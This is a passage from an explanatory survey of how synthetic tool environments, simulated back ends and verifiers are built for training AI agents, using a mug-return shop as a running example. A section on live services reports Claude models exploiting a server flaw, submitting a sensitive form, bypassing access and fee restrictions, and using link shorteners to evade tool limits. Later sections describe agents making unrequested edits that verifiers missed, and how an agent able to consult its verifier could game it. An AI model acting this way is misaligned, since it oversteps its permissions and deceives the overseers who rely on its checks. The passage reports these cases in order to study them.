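To make a task, ToolSpace walks through the graph and executes each call it chooses. At each step, it chooses among the calls whose inputs are available, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Suppose three calls could follow, with weights of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, but the third needs a number that no earlier call has returned. The other two then have probabilities of 0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5% and 0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5%. If the chosen call fails, ToolSpace restores the previous state and tries another.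 Dong and colleagues show one walk that made 28 calls across six environments and backtracked twice.

A language model turns the finished walk into a request that mentions neither the tools nor their order. The model also writes checks on the final state, important intermediate states and returned values. ToolSpace keeps the task if the walk passes every check when replayed from the start. The second condition in SynthAPI's filter is similar.

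Dong and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi K3, carry out the tasks, and fine-tuned other models on 34,376 of the resulting trajectories. Fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, from 23.0 to 41.0 across seven tool-use benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on 653 further tasks raised it to 43.2.

On five of the benchmarks, fine-tuning on ToolSpace's data, which takes its links from real records, raised the model's average from 30.8 to 49.1. When a language model chose the links instead, the average reached 42.3, more than half of the same improvement. Ignoring weights when choosing the next call lowered the average by 4.7 points.

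*ASTRA* (2026), a system from Beike, starts with tools when generating tasks for fine-tuning and with questions when generating them for reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, a language model proposes tool sequences, which *ASTRA* combines into a graph for random walks. For reinforcement learning, it divides a question and its answer into smaller questions, each with its own answer, then writes executable tools for the steps that need them. The verifier can use these intermediate answers to check whether an agent has completed each step.

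### Turning coding problems into tool tasks

Programming exercises already come with instructions, working solutions and correct outputs. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) from Carnegie Mellon University and ByteDance converted such exercises into tool tasks. A language model extracts useful pieces from a problem's solution code and turns them into tools. The agent must solve the problem by calling these tools instead of writing the program.

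In one example, the agent must find the number closest to K in a sorted list it cannot see. One tool returns K and the length of the list, another returns the number at a given position, and a third submits the answer. Suppose the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and K is 8. The agent learns that the list has five numbers, looks up 9, 2 and 5, and submits 9. It gets a reward of 1 because the original solution gives the same answer.

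Each test input for the original problem becomes a starting state, and the solution code supplies the correct result. To check that the tools were sufficient, Du and colleagues had a model write ten candidate programs for solving the problem through tool calls. They kept the environment if at least one program passed every test. SynthAPI's solution can rely on knowing a hidden input in advance, but this program cannot, because it has to work for all of them.

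Du and colleagues also removed tasks that needed fewer than 10 or more than 256 calls, environments with fewer than four tools, and tasks that a test model solved too often. This left more than 80,000 tasks in 13,000 environments. Reinforcement learning on them raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on six other benchmarks from 42.3 to 49.6. Training without these filters raised it only to 46.2. On the retail part of τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers in a setting much like the mug shop, success rose from 41.4% to 54.4%.

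An agent may not need most of the tools to solve a converted problem. Models trained to reason at length sometimes collected all the inputs and worked out the answer themselves, so Du and colleagues made the inputs harder to handle by reasoning alone. These tasks also involve no customer whose wishes the agent has to interpret, so the agent learns more about carrying out a long procedure than about handling requests like Dana's.

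It is not yet clear which order of construction produces the best training tasks. The model Qwen3-8B reached 55.6% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks after training on SynthAPI's data and 49.0% after training on EnvFactory's. But the SynthAPI run used a far larger dataset and only supervised fine-tuning, while the EnvFactory run used 2,575 tasks and added reinforcement learning. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of the generation method.

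### Width and depth

A task's width is the number of requirements it contains, and its depth is the number of calls needed to meet them. Dana's request has three requirements (return the red mug, refund to a gift card, leave the blue mug alone) and needs four calls. If she also wanted to return a plate and a bowl from the same order, the width would rise to five while the depth stayed at four, because `create_return` accepts a list of items. If she had nine orders, the request would still have three requirements, but the agent could need up to 12 calls because it might have to open every order to find the mug.

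SynthAPI's tasks are narrow but fairly deep. The median task combines two things a user can do, while successful attempts used a median of eight tools. *ASTRA* widens some of its tasks by adding preferences or follow-up needs to an existing request. ToolSpace deepens tasks by taking longer walks. Dong and colleagues used it to make a harder version of AutomationBench, a test of workflow automation. On the harder version, the average number of calls rose from 27–44, depending on the model, to 56–61, and seven leading models scored 11 to 38 percentage points lower. The new tasks also involved more environments, so the extra calls may not explain the whole drop.

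The number of calls an agent makes is an unreliable measure of depth, because it depends partly on how the agent works. SynthAPI's agents write short Python programs, each of which can call several tools. If such an agent knew the format of the results in advance, it could handle Dana's request with one program that finds the order, selects the item called "red mug", registers the return and issues the refund.

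Huang, Hua and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition that counts only the turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing its next commands. They distinguish this depth from work, the number of operations needed if the agent already knew the state of the environment. To estimate depth, they gave two models a stated limit of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns and recorded the smallest limit at which either model succeeded.

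By this measure, most generated command-line tasks are shallow. The main test model solved 296 tasks from four generated datasets, and 278 of them (94%) needed no more than three turns. In two of the datasets, nearly nine in ten solved tasks needed only one turn, so an agent could write all its commands without reading any output. One of these datasets had a reported average of 16.3 turns per task. The 94% excludes 314 tasks that the model failed to solve, some of which may be deeper. About 90% of the solved tasks that people had written or reviewed also needed at most three turns.

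Huang, Hua and colleagues found that, among the solved tasks from the human-made datasets, other models had lower pass rates on tasks with greater depth, even after accounting for the amount of work (the rank correlation was −0.31). Once they accounted for depth, the number of turns a model had taken was unrelated to the pass rate. Tasks that were high in work or depth, but not both, were no harder than the rest.

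In one method for generating deeper tasks, a model explored real software and carried out each part of a task before writing it down. Each part contains a problem that appears only when someone runs the commands, and the next part uses the result of solving it. The main test model solved 54 of the 105 tasks made this way, and needed a limit of at least 40 turns for 44 of them. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded in 47% of its attempts. Generation cost about $1.08 per accepted task, not counting the tests of depth.

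### What the feasibility filter misses

A task can pass SynthAPI's filter even if its instruction is ambiguous. Suppose the distractor data give Dana an older order that also contains a red mug, so "the red mug from my order" describes two items. The reference solution still returns item 1042-1, and if the verifier's search happens to find that item first, the task meets both conditions. An agent that returns the other mug then gets 0.

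Checking for clarity requires someone or something to read the request. *ASTRA* scores each request for its fine-tuning data on clarity, realism and whether it requires tools, and drops those that score below a threshold. Dong and colleagues had three experts review every task and its checks for their harder benchmarks, and kept only the tasks that at least two approved. Expert review was feasible for these benchmarks, which have 398 tasks in total, but would be very expensive for the hundreds of thousands in SynthAPI.

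The filter also tries only one correct solution, so it cannot detect a verifier that rejects other correct ones. If Dana wanted to return both mugs, an agent could register one return of two items or two returns of one item each. A verifier that required a single new row in `returns` would reject the second approach, though Dana would get the same refund. Xu and colleagues note that valid sequences of calls often differ in harmless ways, such as the order of two independent lookups.

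A verifier can accept alternative solutions, but its author has to decide which ones. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) gives an example from Calendar Gym in which Alice should have writer access to Bob's project calendar. The verifier searches the database for a permission that makes her either a writer or an owner. It accepts any sequence of calls that produces either permission, though ownership gives Alice more control than requested. A reference solution that makes her a writer would pass the filter whether or not the author meant to allow ownership.

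Finally, the reference solution may succeed where every agent would fail. In the mug task, the solution never calls `find_orders`, so the task would pass the filter even if that tool were broken and an agent had no way to find order 1042. SynthAPI partly corrects for this when it collects training data. A strong model, GLM-5.2, attempts each task up to four times through the agent's normal interface, and Szot and colleagues discard the tasks it never completes. The remaining tasks are possible for an agent, but the check also discards some that are merely hard.

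Results from Calendar Gym suggest how much a solver's advance knowledge can matter. The environment has more than 25 tools and hides other users' private calendars, so an agent often has to work out which calendar a request refers to. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that success fell from roughly 90% to 40% when the instructions no longer gave exact identifiers. An agent with the identifiers is in much the same position as SynthAPI's reference solution. The 50-point difference could come from the extra searching or from descriptions that fit more than one calendar. A developer would want to keep the searching and fix the ambiguous descriptions, but the success rates alone do not separate their effects.

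## Tool calls and what answers them

Partway through the mug task, the agent has found and read Dana's order, so it knows that the red mug is item 1042-1. Its next step is to register the return.

### The path of a call

The model writes the call as text:

```
{"name": "create_return",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "1042", "items": ["1042-1"]}}
```

Special markers around this text show the harness where the call begins and ends. The harness parses the text into a function name and arguments that a program can use. A program then compares the arguments with the tool's schema, which requires an order number and a list of item numbers. If they fit, the `create_return` function runs. It confirms that order 1042 contains the item and that nobody has returned it yet, then writes the changes to the database. The harness passes the result back to the model.

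| | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| `returns` table | none | R1: order 1042, item 1042-1 |
| Red mug's status | delivered | return requested |
| Blue mug's status | delivered | delivered |
| New text in the agent's context | | the call and its result, `{"return_id": "R1"}` |

The agent receives only the return number, which it needs for `issue_refund`. It would have to call `get_order` again to get the mug's new status.

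Suppose the model had written `"items": "red mug"` instead. The argument check would reject the call, the function would not run, and the database would stay as it was. The agent would read an error message and could try again:

```
{"error": "items: expected a list of item numbers, got a string"}
```

Some mistakes get further than this one, and the most serious kind produces no error at all:

| Mistake | Example | What stops it |
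|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | a missing bracket | the parser |
| Wrong type of argument | text instead of a list | the argument check |
| Impossible request | item 1042-7, which is not in the order | the tool's own code |
| Valid but unwanted request | a return of both mugs | nothing, until the verifier checks the result |

Developers also have to decide how heavily to penalise a malformed call. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) end the attempt immediately and give it a reward of −1. Attempts that end normally get 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. The rule saves computation, but it may also teach the model to call a tool when it should not. After training, their 8-billion-parameter model's score on the hallucination tests in BFCL fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect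 that the format rule caused the drop, because it always favours calling a tool over declining.

The call format affects how much an agent can do in a limited number of steps. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, collected attempts of up to 50 steps in two formats. In one, each step was a single JSON call like the one above. In the other, each step was a short Python program that could make many calls and process their results. The agent ran out of steps in 2,055 of 15,220 attempts with JSON, but in only one of 10,509 with Python.

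### Four kinds of back end

The agent reads only the text that comes back, so a real shop does not have to produce it. Developers can choose among four kinds of back end:

| Back end | Cost | Is the state consistent? | Can it be reset? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | fees and waiting time | yes, but other people also change it | often not | outages, usage limits, real harm |
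| Program with its own database | construction, then very little per call | yes, if the code is correct | yes, by restoring the database | bugs, and rules that differ from the real service's |
| Recorded answers | collection, then very little per call | no, if a call changes anything | yes | outdated answers, calls with no recording |
| Language model | one or more model calls per answer | usually | yes, but it may invent different data next time | contradictions and made-up facts |

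### Live services

Live services are realistic and do not have to be built. However, *ParaAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that call several tools in parallel, describes them as impractical for training because of their cost, instability and privacy risks. Wang and colleagues add that many services have no public API.

Reinforcement learning makes these problems worse because it repeats each task many times. If a model made 16 attempts at Dana's task in a real shop, it could issue 16 real refunds, some for the wrong mug. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a system for training agents that use graphical interfaces, includes six simulated applications, among them email, a calendar and a marketplace. These allow tasks that require a login, change stored data or end in an irreversible action.

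Agents can also do things on live sites that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to get data that required an access token or a fee
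- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and says it notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These incidents happened in testing and internal use, but a training run on live sites would create the same risks, with far more attempts.

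### Recorded answers

A replay back end stores the answers to earlier calls and returns the stored answer when an agent repeats a call. This works if the answer does not depend on what the agent has done. Dong and colleagues use replay only for tools that meet this condition, including web search.

In the shop, replay would go wrong as soon as the agent registered the return. The stored answer to `get_order` lists the red mug as "delivered", so the agent would still read "delivered" after a successful call to `create_return`. It might conclude that the call had failed and register a second return. A developer could store a separate answer for each possible history of changes, but the number of recordings would grow very quickly.

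Lee and colleagues identify this problem in SynthAgent, a system that generates tasks along with simulated tools. SynthAgent stores one answer per call within each task, so repeated attempts receive the same data. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on SynthAgent's data, its score fell from 15.4% to 6.3% on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated everyday applications. The unchanging answers may be the reason, although SynthAgent's tasks also differ from AppWorld's in other ways.

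Replay also can't answer a call that nobody recorded. *ParaAgent* therefore combines it with fixed rules and a language model. The rules first check that the tool exists and that the arguments fit its schema. If the cache has no stored answer, the model, fine-tuned on 241,949 real requests and responses, writes one, and the system saves it for later. Such a cache saves money on lookups, but for a tool like `get_order` it would have the same problem as SynthAgent's cache unless it took earlier changes into account.

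### Applications written by language models

A program with its own database avoids outdated answers because each call reads the current state. Writing such programs by hand is slow, so several groups use language models to write them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to build Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 applications with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks.

Unlike SynthAPI, Agent World Model writes the tasks first and then builds the application around them. Given the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 proposes 1,000 kinds of application and writes ten tasks for each. It then designs only the database tables and tools that those tasks need, fills the tables with sample data, and writes the tools' code and the checks for each task. The median application has 18 tables, 35 tools and 1,944 lines of code.

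The pipeline tests the database, the sample data and the code by running them. If something fails, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. More than 85% of these components worked on the first attempt, and the whole process cost about $57 per 100 applications.

This test catches code that crashes, but not code that runs and does the wrong thing. A version of `create_return` that marked both mugs as returned would pass. When Wang and colleagues had two other models inspect 100 of the applications, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs, such as empty values. Bugs made 14.0% of tasks impossible to complete according to GPT-5.1, and 11.5% according to Claude Sonnet 4.5. During training, about 4% of attempts ran into an error in the environment.

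Wang and colleagues trained three models by reinforcement learning on 526 of the applications. Each training step ran 1,024 separate copies at once, for 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 53.8% to 65.9% on BFCL, from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, which uses real services. None of these benchmarks used applications from the training data.

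*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests its applications more directly. It starts from existing collections of tasks and uses a language model to identify the kind of application each task would need. The model then plans the application's data, rules and tools, and writes the code one tool at a time.

Two language models then test the application. The first sees the current data and the list of tools, but not the code, and makes a call that may be valid or deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that does not exist. The second reads the code, the result of the call and the changes in the data, and decides whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100 such calls, EnvScaler discards the application if fewer than 85% passed, so an application can pass with up to 15 faulty results. The tests would catch a `create_return` that marked both mugs if the first model happened to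 return one item from a larger order.

EnvScaler produced 191 applications and about 7,000 tasks. Applications cost about $1.02 each, including $0.77 for the tests. Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on recorded attempts in 140 applications, then used the other 51 for reinforcement learning. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 28.9% to 37.0% after fine-tuning and to 41.9% after reinforcement learning. On τ-bench, it rose from 38.2% to 44.8% after both stages.

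Wang and colleagues found EnvScaler's tasks less reliable than Agent World Model's, despite EnvScaler's stricter tests. The two models that inspected Agent World Model judged that bugs blocked 57.1% and 46.8% of EnvScaler's tasks. This comparison comes from the developers of the competing system and relies on language models as inspectors. Song and colleagues' own inspection rated EnvScaler's applications highly for correctness. A plausible explanation for Wang and colleagues' result is that EnvScaler tests single calls, and a task can be impossible even if every tool works, for example because a necessary tool is missing. Agent World Model designs its tools around the tasks, which makes such gaps less likely.

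Training results do not show which system is better. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench (39.4% against 33.5%) but much worse on BFCL (36.8% against 65.9%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks EnvScaler started from may overlap with τ²-bench.

In both systems, the rules of a generated shop come from a language model's idea of how shops work, and Song and colleagues note that these rules may differ from a real company's. Their applications also lack the delays and network faults of a real service.

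### Tools simulated by a language model

A language model can also answer the calls itself, so nobody has to write the application. Lee and colleagues built SimSAT, which needs only descriptions of the tools. It created 1,062 tools in 65 imaginary applications and used them to produce 13,506 trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. GLM-5.1 acted as both the agent and the tools.

SimSAT has no database. To answer a call, the simulator reads the tool's description, the arguments, the task, a profile of an invented user, and the earlier calls to the same application with their answers, which are the only record of the state. In one example, the task is to remove every item that costs more than $20 from a shopping cart. When the agent first asks to see the cart, the simulator invents five items, two of them above the limit. The agent removes those two and looks at the cart again, and the simulator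 correctly lists the remaining three. No program calculated the totals, but they are consistent throughout with a fee of $3.99 and a tax of 8.5%.

A program rejects calls with missing or wrongly typed arguments and returns an error without using the simulator. For valid calls, a program checks the format of the simulator's answer, and GLM-5.1 then judges whether the answer fits the history. If either check fails, the simulator tries again, which happened for about 4% of calls. In the Python format, 1,201 of 10,509 attempts ended because the simulator produced no acceptable answer or ran out of time, sometimes because one program made too many calls.

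Lee and colleagues had a stronger model check 26,716 of the answers, taken from 1,000 successful trajectories, and it judged 96.0% of them valid. Most of the calls did not depend on an earlier change. Among 469 that did, such as viewing the cart a second time, it judged 88.7% of the answers valid.

Even a 4% error rate matters in a long attempt. These trajectories averaged about 27 calls, so if errors were independent, only about a third (0.96²⁷) would be error-free. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster. The judge may also miss errors, since it is a language model working from the same history. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulators, avoids this problem by comparing simulators' answers with those of real programs.

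Lee and colleagues also tested how much consistency matters for training. They produced a second dataset with a simulator that could not see earlier calls, then compared the two on AppWorld's harder tasks:

| Model | Untrained | Simulator without history | Simulator with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.4% | 45.1% | 65.4% |

History helped every model tested, though by very different amounts. Much of the improvement remained even when models trained on answers that ignored everything the agent had done, perhaps because the recordings still contained a strong agent's planning and choice of tools. Inconsistent answers can also do harm. On the two-application tasks of OfficeBench, a test of office work, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 63.2% to 58.4% after training without history, but rose to 78.2% after training with history.

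### Simulation compared with execution

Szot and colleagues compare SynthAPI, which runs its tools as programs, with two systems that simulate them. The scores are for 417 AppWorld tasks known as Test-Challenge:

| Training data | Source of the tools' answers | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.7% | 26.4% |
| ToolACE | language model | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| SimSAT | language model with history | 58.8% | 65.4% |
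| SynthAPI | program with a database | 66.4% | 77.0% |

SynthAPI scores highest, but the datasets differ in many ways besides the back end. ToolACE consists mostly of simple lookups, so its low scores are weak evidence about simulation in general. SynthAPI's full dataset is far larger than SimSAT's, and its models trained on it for four passes. With only 32,768 tasks, SynthAPI reached 45.0% and 56.2%, less than SimSAT. The demonstrations also came from different models, GLM-5.2 for SynthAPI and GLM-5.1 for SimSAT.

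The testing conditions differed too. Szot and colleagues took the scores for ToolACE and SimSAT from Lee and colleagues, who had measured the untrained 9B model at 15.4%, compared with 26.4% in Szot and colleagues' own test. This 11-point difference is almost as large as SynthAPI's lead over SimSAT on that model.

A fairer comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained models on the same tasks and tools with two back ends. In one version, Agent World Model's programs answered the calls, and in the other, GPT-5 did:

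| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | Simulated tools | Executed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 4B | 54.9% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| BFCL | 8B | 53.8% | 52.5% | 65.9% |
| BFCL | 14B | 61.3% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8% | 13.7% | 22.6% |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.4% | 31.3% | 33.5% |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.7% | 31.4% | 39.0% |

Executed tools also gave higher scores at all three model sizes on MCP-Universe. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to consistent state. If that fully explained it, the gap should be widest on tasks with many dependent calls, but the two versions scored about the same on BFCL's multi-turn tasks (38.0% against 37.8% for the 4B model, and 51.9% against 52.4% for the 14B model). Most of the gap on BFCL came from single-turn questions.

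Better scoring could explain part of the difference. When a program runs the tools, the verifier can inspect the resulting database instead of relying on the transcript, which is all a simulator leaves. Wang and colleagues also trained models on the executed tools with a judge given only the transcript. Those models scored 51.9%, 55.5% and 65.4% on BFCL, within four points of the models trained on simulated tools. Executing the tools may therefore help as much by making success easier to check as by giving the agent better tool responses.

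The two methods also differ in cost. SimSAT's trajectories cost about $0.54 each, including the final quality check, and developers can reuse them for any number of models. In reinforcement learning, each attempt needs new answers to its tool calls. A single training step in Wang and colleagues' set-up has 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns, so it could require about 20,000 calls to GPT-5. A simulator might also give Dana a different order in each attempt, which would make the scores within a group harder to compare. So simulation is better suited to producing demonstrations for tools that nobody has programmed, and execution is better suited to reinforcement learning.

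### Users who act

Some of the replies an agent receives come from a user, usually played by a second language model. Li and colleagues describe several environments of this kind, including UserBench, in which the user reveals preferences gradually and the agent has to ask about unclear goals.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the user tools. In its telephone-support tasks, the agent works with the phone company's records and the user has a simulated phone. If a customer has no mobile data, the agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to explain what to do and find out whether it worked. The shop would need the same kind of cooperation if it required a photo of the mug, because only Dana could take one.

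The formal description extends the partially observable Markov decision process to two players. Each has their own actions and observations, and the state combines the agent's database, the user's database and the history of the conversation:

S = S_agent × S_user × S_history

In each turn, one player either calls a tool or sends a message. The agent succeeds if the user's phone works at the end. Barres and colleagues combined small faults, such as airplane mode being on, into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. They checked that each task's solution works and that the problem remains until every step is complete. This is stricter than SynthAPI's filter, which tests only the start and the end.

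These tasks were difficult for the models of 2025. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them, compared with 74% of the benchmark's retail tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from working with a user, Barres and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent controlled the phone directly. Success rates in that version were 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

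Simulated users make mistakes of their own, such as asking for something that contradicts their instructions. Human reviewers read a sample of conversations and counted the errors:

| Tasks | Conversations with a user error | Conversations in which the error made success impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone support | 16% | 6% |

At the simulated user's error rate in retail, even a perfect agent would fail about one conversation in eight. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telephone support to the user's tools. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the simulated user can look it up instead of making up an answer. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, the agent cost $0.086 per task and the simulated user added $0.059.

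Practice with a simulated user seems to teach agents to ask for missing information. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on two sets of trajectories. In one set, the agent received the full request at the start, and in the other it had to learn the details from a simulated user. On BFCL tasks where the request lacks a necessary detail, the model scored 22.0% before training, 23.5% after training on full requests and 30.5% after training with the simulated user. On ordinary multi-turn tasks, it scored higher after training on full requests (49.5%) than after training with the simulated user (45.5%). Training on both sets gave the highest overall score.

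## How an attempt is judged

When the agent in the mug task calls `issue_refund`, the tool replies that it has refunded $12. That reply is an observation, which the agent can read and act on. After the attempt, the verifier examines the result and gives a verdict, which the training program converts into a reward. Developers call both of these "feedback", but they have different uses:

| | Observation | Verdict |
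|---|---|---|
| When it arrives | after each action | usually after the whole attempt |
| What uses it | the agent, to choose its next action | the training program, to change the weights |
| Example | `{"return_id": "R1"}` | 1 or 0 |
| What it affects | the rest of this attempt | later attempts at any task |

Li and colleagues list program output and web page text as observations, and correct answers or correct formatting as grounds for reward. An error message is also an observation, so it carries no penalty unless the developer adds one. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday applications, the tests run only when the agent marks the task complete, according to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An agent fails if it runs out of turns or context before doing so.

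Developers usually hide the verdict from the agent. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) trains agents on generated websites without ever showing them a site's database, the conditions for success or the verifier's output. If the shop's agent could consult the verifier, it could keep changing the tables until it got a 1, without working out what Dana wanted. A coding agent may run some tests itself during an attempt, and their output is then an observation, even if the verifier later runs the same tests to reach its verdict.

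### Five kinds of verifier

| Verifier | A check for the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference answer | asked for the price of the red mug, the agent must answer 12 | what the agent did |
| Tests on the final state | the tables contain the right return and refund, and nothing else has changed | the message to Dana |
| Software tests | after the agent repairs `create_return`, returning one mug leaves the other alone | the quality of the code |
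| Rubric scored by a model | the message to Dana gives the right amount and method | whatever the model cannot see or misjudges |
| Human judgement | an experienced shop assistant approves of how the agent handled the request | whatever the assistant overlooks |

When a task is only to look something up, the agent's reply can be compared with a reference answer. For these tasks, *Fara-1.5* stores in advance either the answer or a database query that produces it. This comparison does not work for Dana's request, because an agent could write "I have refunded $12 to a gift card" without calling any tool. Even an honest report can be wrong. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes a case in which everything the user could see looked correct, and the only error was the data type of a stored field.

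Software tests suit tasks whose result is a program. Suppose that `create_return` has a bug that marks every item in an order as returned, and the agent's task is to repair it. Barber and Denain describe two groups of tests that coding benchmarks use for such tasks. Some tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, while others pass at the start and must keep passing:

```
def test_return_one_item():      # must start passing
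    create_return("1042", ["1042-1"])
    assert status("1042-2") == "delivered"

def test_unknown_item():         # must keep passing
    assert is_error(create_return("1042", ["1042-7"]))
```

One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed pointed out that many programs can pass the same tests, though some are better designed than others.

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, which a language model applies to the agent's work. Huang and colleagues place rubrics between a plain verdict of right or wrong and a general preference for one answer over another. A rubric for the agent's message to Dana could have four items:

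- It says that the refund is $12 and goes to a gift card.
- It makes clear that the blue mug is not part of the return.
- It promises nothing that the shop's records do not support.
- It does not ask for information that Dana has already given.

People can judge all of this and more, but they are slow and expensive, and Huang and colleagues note that human judgement is also subjective. A single training step in Wang and colleagues' Agent World Model uses 1,024 attempts, which would take people about 170 hours to judge at ten minutes each.

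### Testing for unwanted changes

AppWorld, which Trivedi, Khot and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests the final state for more than the stated goal. AppWorld's nine applications have 457 operations and 101 database tables, with about 370,000 rows describing some 100 invented people, according to *ProST* (2025). The 750 tasks come from 250 templates, such as buying a shirt of a given colour and size. People wrote the tests by hand. According to *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), the tests compare the database before and after the attempt and check for "all the expected and no unexpected changes". They do not prescribe a sequence of calls, so an agent can use any sequence that leaves the right records.

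In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained models on AppWorld's 90 training tasks and counted a test task as solved only if every check passed. They left out two of the 57 development tasks because the task definitions contained bugs.

Tests need to look for unexpected changes, as the shop example shows. The `verify` function for the mug task rejects a return of both mugs, which a check for a gift-card refund alone would not. But it examines only the returns, the refunds and the two mugs. If the shop had a fifth tool, `update_address`, the function would accept an agent that handled the return correctly but also changed Dana's address.

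The opposite approach is to store the database that the reference solution leaves and require an exact match. This would catch the changed address, but it could reject correct work. If the shop recorded the time of each return, no agent would match the stored time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, compares the final records with a stored correct state and catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. This can work if the request determines every field compared.

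Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, avoid both problems by testing the difference between the two databases. A program lists every row that the attempt added, deleted or changed. The task's author specifies the changes that must appear and the fields that do not matter. Any other change fails the task. In a simplified version of their format, the check for the mug task would be:

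```
expected = [
  {"change": "added", "table": "returns", "count": 1,
   "where": {"order_id": "1042", "items": ["1042-1"]}},
  {"change": "added", "table": "refunds", "count": 1,
   "where": {"amount": 12, "method": "gift_card"}},
  {"change": "updated", "table": "order_items", "count": 1,
   "where": {"item_id": "1042-1", "status": "return requested"}},
]
ignored_fields = ["created_at"]
```

The three checks give different verdicts on the same results:

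| Result of the attempt | Any gift-card refund | Exact match | Expected changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct return and refund, at a different time from the reference solution | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Both mugs returned and $26 refunded to a gift card | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Correct return and refund, but a new address for Dana | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| No changes, but a message that the refund is complete | rejects | rejects | rejects |

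Agents also make unwanted changes in practice. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested three models on a task involving a record of a planned change and found 20 cases of damage. In 18 of them, the agent did not change the record's status but edited something else, such as the description or the implementation plan. The environment's own verifier marked all 18 as successes because it checked only the fields named in the goal.

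Some requirements can't be checked by looking at the database. If Dana had two red mugs and did not say which one she meant, an agent that guessed would sometimes return the right one and pass every state test. Chen and colleagues therefore record the questions the agent asks the simulated user. One of their measures counts a task as solved only if the agent passes the state tests and asks every necessary question.

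### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The tests for the mug task only have to compare a few rows, while the agent has to find the order, identify the item and make the right calls. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, calls this kind of difference the asymmetry of verification. Its size and direction depend on the task:

| Effort to check compared with effort to do | Wei's examples |
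|---|---|
| Much less | a sudoku; the code for a site like Instagram |
| About the same | the sum of two 900-digit numbers |
| Much more | the facts in an essay; the claim that a new diet is healthy |

Preparation can make checking easier. A competition problem may take hours to solve, but anyone with the answer key can mark it in seconds, and a good set of tests makes a program similarly quick to check. The mug task is easy to check because its author put order 1042 in the database and therefore knows which rows should change. If a real customer sent the same request, nobody would have prepared the answer, and a checker would have to search for the order just as the agent did.

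Developers can create a task by removing part of a finished piece of work, so that they know a solution exists and how to recognise it. *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a completed change to a program. The developer deletes the new code, keeps its tests and asks the agent to write the code again. For search tasks, a model writes a question and answer from a document, and other models confirm that the document answers the question. The agent must then find the document itself.

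Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole fields. In mathematics and programming, good new problems are hard to produce and solve, but solutions are easy to check objectively, so a simple program can train an agent far more capable than itself. In creative writing, health care and policy, anyone can propose a task, but judging the result requires expertise or years of waiting for the consequences.

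### Why training favours checkable work

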